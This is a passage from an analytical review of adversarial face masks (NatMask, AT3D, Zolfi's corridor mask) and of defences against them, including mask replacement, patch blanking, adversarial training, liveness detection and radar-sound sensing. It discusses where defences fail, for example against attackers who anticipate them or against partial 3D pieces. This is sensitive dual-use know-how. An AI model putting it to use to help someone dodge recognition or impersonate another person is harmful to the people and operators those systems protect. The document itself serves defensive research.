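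For physical use, the designers print the pattern on A4 paper and attach it to an ordinary mask. They tested NatMask on two face datasets, four public recognition models and three commercial services. VIPL reports that the masks work against unfamiliar models, both digitally and when printed, and that they work far better than ordinary masks. But its announcement omits the success rates, the number of people who wore the prints, and whether the commercial services received photographs of wearers or digital pictures.

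It reports in one sentence that people rated faces with NatMask as more natural than faces altered by other adversarial methods, but doesn't give the number of raters, their scores or the question they answered. The announcement also claims that the masks "look as normal as regular masks", which is a much stronger statement. In the vehicle study, the attack rated most natural still scored more than a point below an unaltered vehicle. Supporting the stronger claim would require ratings of NatMask next to ordinary masks, preferably on people and not only in pictures.

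### Smooth surfaces on rigid pieces

The AT3D pieces have raised surfaces, so their designers also have to consider whether the shape looks like a face. Yang and colleagues say that pieces from their coefficient search look better than those from the free search, which produces stray points and self-intersecting surfaces.

Measuring surface smoothness can capture part of this difference. A simple measure is how far each point lies from the average of its neighbours. If a point on the nose sticks out by 25 mm and its neighbours by 23 and 22.5 mm, the neighbours average 22.75 mm and the point deviates by 2.25 mm. A point at 9 mm between neighbours at 23 and 31 mm deviates by 18 mm, which indicates a deep pit in the surface.

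A smoothness measure can catch gross defects, but a smooth surface doesn't always look natural. A featureless dome would score better than a real nose with its nostrils and creases. The measure also doesn't account for colour, the visible edge where the piece meets the skin, or the stiffness of the material when the wearer smiles. Smoothness is computed from the shape alone and SSIM from a picture and a reference, so their scores can't be compared to rank a rigid piece against a cloth mask.

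Even if a piece passes a liveness check, a person nearby might notice the false nose bridge stuck over the real one. This may not matter at an unattended phone or door, but in a crowd a rigid piece over the eyes and nose would probably attract more attention than a patterned cloth mask, because people could not mistake it for an everyday garment.

### Patterned masks after the pandemic

Zolfi and colleagues do not report testing how conspicuous their mask was to observers in the corridor trial. Decorated masks were common in 2021, so the brightly coloured pattern may well have passed as a fashion item, but no data from the trial support that. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and there were no unsuspecting members of the public in the corridor.

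How conspicuous an adversarial mask is also depends on how many other people wear masks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people in a station wear one and 80 of those masks have a pattern. A guard who wanted to check every patterned mask would have to stop 80 people. If only 20 people wear a mask and two of those masks have a pattern, the guard can easily check both. An adversarial mask is far more conspicuous in the second case, although its SSIM is the same.

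Most countries had dropped their mask rules by 2023, and in many places masks are now unusual. They may still go unnoticed in hospitals or in cities where people wore them before 2020. Where masks are rare, SASMask and NatMask would make their wearers stand out even if they imitated ordinary masks perfectly. A convincing print of a bare lower face might go unnoticed, but only from far enough away that nobody sees the mask's edge.

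Researchers could measure how conspicuous a mask is directly by sending people through a public place in plain, decorated and adversarial masks, then asking passers-by what they had noticed. The passers-by should not know beforehand that the study is about masks, since people asked to rate a mask look at it far more closely than passers-by do. The sample would also have to be large. If none of 30 passers-by noticed anything, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of noticing would still extend to 12%.

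## Tests of countermeasures

The operator can change the recognition system to reduce the effect of an adversarial mask's pattern, even if nobody around the wearer notices the mask. The most direct way is to cover the pattern before the image reaches the network. Zolfi and colleagues did this with the software they had used to design the mask.

### Painting a plain mask over the worn one

Digital mask replacement takes place between face detection and the embedding step. The software draws a standard blue mask over whatever mask the person is wearing. The network then receives the wearer's eyes and forehead with an ordinary mask instead of the adversarial pattern.

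Zolfi and colleagues tried this on about 10,000 photographs of 100 people with the adversarial mask drawn on, and the recognition rate rose from 0.4% to 65.5%. For faces from the corridor footage, in which people wore the real adversarial mask, it rose from 5.72% to 57.3%.

Replacement can't be expected to do better than a plain mask, because the lower face stays hidden. In the corridor, the system recognised people in 53.04% of frames when they wore a real blue mask and in 74.83% when they wore none. Replacement therefore removed the whole effect of the pattern, but the mask still reduced recognition by covering the face. Replacement's four-point lead over the real blue mask probably means little, because participants wore the patterned and blue masks on separate walks, and their templates contained digitally drawn masks, which look more like another drawn mask than a real one.

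Zolfi and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 participants the system would have identified after replacement, but it would probably have identified most of them. It recognised people in masks with ordinary printed faces in only about 30% of frames and still identified at least 25 of them, and after replacement the recognition rate was 57.3%.

The simulated result is lower than one would expect. Blue masks drawn on ordinary photographs had an average similarity of 0.547 to the templates that included masked pictures, far above the threshold of 0.38, so a third of the pictures would fail only if the scores varied widely. Parts of the adversarial pattern may have remained visible around the edge of the blue mask, or the test may have used bare-face templates, against which the blue mask averaged only 0.399.

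### If the system doesn't notice the mask

In both tests, the researchers knew that everyone was wearing a mask. A working system would have to detect masks itself, and Zhu and colleagues showed that a mask detector can miss most masks printed with a face. If replacement works as well as it did in the corridor whenever a mask is detected, a system that detects 91% of masks would recognise the wearer in about 53% of frames (0.91 × 57.3 + 0.09 × 5.72). If it detects only 7%, as with Zhu and colleagues' optimised prints, the rate would be about 9%. The calculation combines results from different masks and cameras, so it only illustrates how much recognition depends on the detector.

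An operator could avoid the problem by painting a mask on every face image, but the system would then recognise bare faces about as poorly as masked ones. An option that loses less accuracy is to compare both the original and the painted image with the template and use the higher score. Bare faces would keep their high scores, and the pattern on a dodging mask would no longer help its wearer. But strangers would get two chances to match, so a false acceptance rate of 1% could rise to almost 2%. The rule also wouldn't help against impersonation, because the original image could still match the victim. Zolfi and colleagues tested neither option.

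They also didn't test an attacker who expects the mask to be replaced. If the blue mask covers the pattern completely, the pattern can't affect the embedding, so the attacker would have to cause an error in an earlier step, such as mask or landmark detection. These steps are often carried out by neural networks too, which are vulnerable to the same kind of optimisation.

### If the attacker anticipates the defence

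*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such an attacker can gain against a related defence. In this defence, one network marks the pixels that belong to an adversarial patch, and the system blanks them out. A recognition network trained on faces with irregular holes then identifies the face from the remaining pixels.

For the main test, the system had to pick the right person from a fixed list of 100. The attacker computed a separate patch for each photograph, and one of the patch shapes was a respirator covering the lower face. Without a defence, the network recognised nobody in this patch. The table shows its accuracy with several defences, first when the attacker considered only the recognition network and then when the attacker knew the defence and computed the patch to defeat it as well:

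| Defence | Defence ignored | Defence anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the picture | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Smoothing of areas with sharp contrasts | 13.35% | 0.00% |
| Segment and Complete, an earlier blanking method | 79.24% | 69.83% |
| RADAP, blanking marked pixels only | 87.46% | 4.61% |
| RADAP, blanking whole squares | 83.55% | 81.81% |

Blanking only the marked pixels was the best defence in one column. It was nearly useless in the other because the attacker could adjust the patch until the marking network failed to mark it, and the pattern then reached the recognition network as before.

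The version in the last row divides the 112-by-112-pixel picture into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. If the marking network flags more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a square, the system blanks the whole square. If the patch fills a square and the attacker hides 90% of it from the marking network, about 20 pixels remain flagged, so the system still blanks the square. The rule lowers accuracy by about four percentage points when the attacker ignores the defence, because it also blanks some useful skin around the patch.

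Liu and colleagues then applied the defence, without retraining the marking network, to five recognition models that compare embeddings. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the models using the version with squares recognised 67% to 93% of people with the respirator patch, compared with 98% to 99.5% of people without a patch. They did not test an attacker who anticipates the defence on these models, which are closer to what a camera network or a phone would use.

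The best of the five models was a transformer. After simple JPEG compression, it recognised 77% of people in the respirator patch, compared with at most 2% for the four convolutional networks. But a transformer of the same design recognised only 6% after JPEG compression in the test with a fixed list, so the design alone doesn't make a model resistant.

These experiments were entirely digital. The marking network learned from patches of computed noise in random shapes, and it may find a smooth fabric print or a 3D piece with plausible skin colours harder to detect. The results also do not show how often the system would blank a harmless decorated mask. That mistake would matter less than missing an attack, because the blank, like the mask, hides only the lower face.

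### Training against adversarial masks

Replacement and blanking do not change how the recognition network responds to the pattern. Zolfi and colleagues also proposed adversarial training, which trains the network on faces wearing universal and tailored adversarial masks. They reported results only for replacement.

Adversarial training looks for network weights w that minimise

average over faces of [largest loss the attacker can cause with a pattern δ]

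The program alternates between computing patterns that fool the current network and adjusting the weights so that the network gives the right answer despite them. Kilany and Mahfouz note that this takes longer than ordinary training because the program must keep generating new attacks. They also warn that a network hardened against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to others.

*FACESEC* provides direct evidence of this for masks. The researchers retrained five networks with a method called DOA, which places a rectangle at a damaging position on each training face and fills it with an adversarial pattern. They then attacked these networks with masks carrying a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells, coarse enough for cloth. The masks still caused a wrong answer more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks.

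FaceNet was the exception, as retraining cut the success rate of the masks from 100% to 24% (100 pictures, exact 95% confidence interval 16% to 34%). The same retraining protected FaceNet much less well against eyeglass frames and stickers. It protected another network, VGGFace, well against frames and stickers but very little against masks, so resistance to rectangles is a poor predictor of resistance to masks.

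Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result with DOA on a different network. The network recognised only 1.2% of people with the respirator patch, so DOA gave almost no protection against this kind of mask. Accuracy on unaltered faces was also lower, at 80% compared with 89% for a network with ordinary training.

Zolfi and colleagues had proposed training a network on adversarial masks, but neither experiment did this. Such training might work better, since the training images would show changes to the part of the face that the mask covers. A fair test would have to compute new masks against the retrained network, because an attacker with access to that network could do the same. Testing just the old pattern would show only that the network had become resistant to one design.

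### Adversarial masks and models trained on plain masks

Since 2020, many developers have trained their networks on faces with plain masks added. There seems to be no published test of an adversarial mask against such a network. The closest evidence is an experiment by Liu and colleagues with three versions of one network. One had ordinary training, one had practised on faces with rectangular holes, and one had practised on faces with irregular holes. The table shows how many people in the respirator patch each recognised, with the patch left in place and with its exact area blanked:

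| Training | Patch in place | Patch blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces | 0% | 62% |
| Rectangular holes | 0% | 83% |
| Irregular holes | 0% | 87% |

Training the network on covered faces improved results by up to 25 percentage points once the pattern was removed, but did not help while the pattern was present. The network had learned to recognize partly covered faces, but not to ignore misleading features.

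Networks trained on plain masks would probably have the same weakness against an attacker with full access. The experiment can't show how they would respond to a universal print computed on a different model, which is a weaker attack. If they rely mainly on the eyes, such a print might add little to the effect of a plain mask. To test this, researchers would only need to try Zolfi and colleagues' published mask and a plain one on a model trained for masked faces.

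### What liveness signals measure

Liveness detection is another defense against impersonation. According to *Face De-Identification*, it limits the usefulness of flat accessories, but masks with a realistic shape are harder to catch. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the signals that detectors use.

Texture analysis is the cheapest countermeasure, since it needs only an ordinary colour camera. One classical method records which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than it and counts how often each arrangement occurs across the face. Skin with pores and fine lines gives different counts from painted resin. The method works less well on silicone masks, whose surface is more realistic, and a blurred picture can hide the difference.

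Detectors can also look for natural movement. Most masks are too stiff to follow the mouth and cheeks, so their motion between frames differs from that of a bare face. *UiAs* notes that a high-fidelity mask moves with its wearer, which weakens this signal.

A depth camera measures the distance to each point on the face. This exposes a flat photograph or screen, but a good 3D mask has a nose and eye sockets in the right places. Infrared cameras respond to material, because silicone, resin and paper reflect some infrared wavelengths differently from skin, even when their visible colours match. Thermal cameras measure heat, but a mask warms up after someone has worn it for a while. According to Jiang and colleagues, methods that combine several kinds of camera are highly resistant to changes in the surroundings, but the extra equipment makes them expensive.

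Pulse detection uses the slight change in skin colour as blood flows through the face with each heartbeat. At 72 beats per minute, an ordinary camera recording 30 frames per second captures 25 frames per beat. A program averages the colour of a patch of skin in each frame and looks for a regular rhythm. A mask has no blood supply, so the rhythm should be missing. But uneven lighting, camera noise or a slight head movement can hide such small changes. The person also has to stay in view for several beats, which is easier to arrange at a payment terminal than on a pavement.

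A detector can miss a piece that covers only part of the face, like those made with AT3D, if it measures skin elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues describe one method that measures the pulse in the lower half of the face and another that compares how the forehead reflects two wavelengths. If someone wore a piece over the eyes and nose, both methods would measure real skin. To detect the piece, a method would have to compare regions of the face and find one that differs from the rest.

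### Detectors that use ordinary cameras

Recent detectors try to extract more information from colour pictures. Jiang and colleagues start from a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text. They describe the two categories, real faces and 3D masks, with facts from a knowledge graph, such as the materials that masks are made of. The program selects the facts relevant to each picture and, during training, discards parts of the picture that don't help to separate the categories, such as the background. This is meant to stop the detector from relying on the surroundings instead of the mask.

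They report better results than earlier methods under both familiar and new recording conditions, including with high-fidelity masks unlike those in the training data. The task is still to separate real faces from 3D masks, with no category for a face that is partly real and partly printed.

*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.9% for AttackNet V2.2, a compact convolutional network trained on five combined datasets. The mask attacks in these data use replicas, including silicone masks of six people. The other attacks use printed photographs and replayed videos, so the accuracy figure does not cover adversarial masks.

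Because the datasets were combined, the network had also seen examples of each kind of attack before the test. Kuznetsov and colleagues say that detectors' accuracy can fall from above 95% to below 50% on an unfamiliar kind of attack. In one earlier study they cite, the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates rose from about 4% to about 40% on a new dataset. The study of nylon masks also found large differences between detectors on a material they had not seen in training. A partial adversarial piece would be unfamiliar to all of these detectors, so their accuracy on replicas is a poor guide to their accuracy on such a piece.

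### Radar and sound

*UiAs* avoids the camera's limits by sending out radar waves at 76 to 81 GHz and sound at 17 to 22 kHz and analysing the reflections. Skin and mask materials respond differently to both, but the shape of a face affects the reflections much more than its material does. A detector trained on a few people therefore learns their faces and fails on anyone else.

The radar and the loudspeaker sit side by side, so the shape of the face affects both signals in similar ways. *UiAs* therefore converts the signals into comparable lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other. Suppose Anna's face shape contributes 10 to both signals, while her skin adds 2 to the radar signal and 0.5 to the sound signal. The difference between 12 and 10.5 is 1.5. If Ben's shape contributes 7 and his skin also adds 2 and 0.5, his signals are 9 and 7.5, and the difference is again 1.5. The subtraction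 removes the effect of shape and leaves part of the effect of the material. The system then measures the cosine similarity between this remainder and a stored reference for skin.

The researchers tested *UiAs* on 14 people at a distance of about 20 cm. It was 99.38% accurate for people in its training data and 93.25% accurate for new people. For new people, it accepted 4.8% of mask presentations and rejected 8.7% of real faces. Without the subtraction, accuracy on new people fell to 53.25%, little better than guessing. A detector that used only camera pictures accepted 99% of the masks in the same test.

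The test with new people used only the team's one customised silicone mask, so the result may not hold for other masks. In separate tests with latex and resin masks, accuracy was at least 92.2%.

These were full replicas. The design of *UiAs* assumes that the camera has already rejected masks with visible edges or with uncovered skin that doesn't match, and a partial piece would have to pass that check. The assumption may not hold for AT3D pieces, because four commercial liveness services passed between 82% and 96% of people wearing them. Partial pieces also leave much of the face uncovered, so the radar and sound would reach a good deal of real skin.

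Printed cloth masks raise a different problem because their wearers are live people in face coverings, and *UiAs* is designed to accept live people in ordinary face coverings. It was at least 90.7% accurate when live people and replica wearers both had their faces partly covered. If the system works as intended, it will let someone in an adversarial cloth mask through to the recognition step, where the pattern takes effect.

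### Asking people to lower the mask

Taking the mask off removes both the pattern and the cloth. In the corridor, this would have restored recognition to about 75% of frames, well above the 57% that replacement achieved. It also requires no knowledge of how the attacker computed the pattern. *UiAs* mentions border control and mobile banking as settings where an operator can require people to remove face coverings.

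A dodging mask doesn't help someone get through a passport gate, because travelers have to prove who they are and a failed match sends them to an officer. An impersonation mask is more dangerous because a successful match raises no alarm. The officer therefore has to ask everyone in a mask to lower it before the comparison, not only those the system rejects. Up close, the officer may also notice a printed chin or a rigid piece that the software did not detect.

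A phone or payment terminal can apply a similar rule without staff by refusing masked faces and asking for a passcode instead. This depends on the device's mask detector, which may fail to detect a mask with a face printed on it.

People don't have to stop for a street camera. Most passers-by aren't on its watchlist, so a failed match gives no reason to question a particular person. Staff would have to approach everyone in a mask, including people who wear one for their health, and the person they were looking for might walk on before they arrived. That leaves the operator with automatic measures such as replacement.
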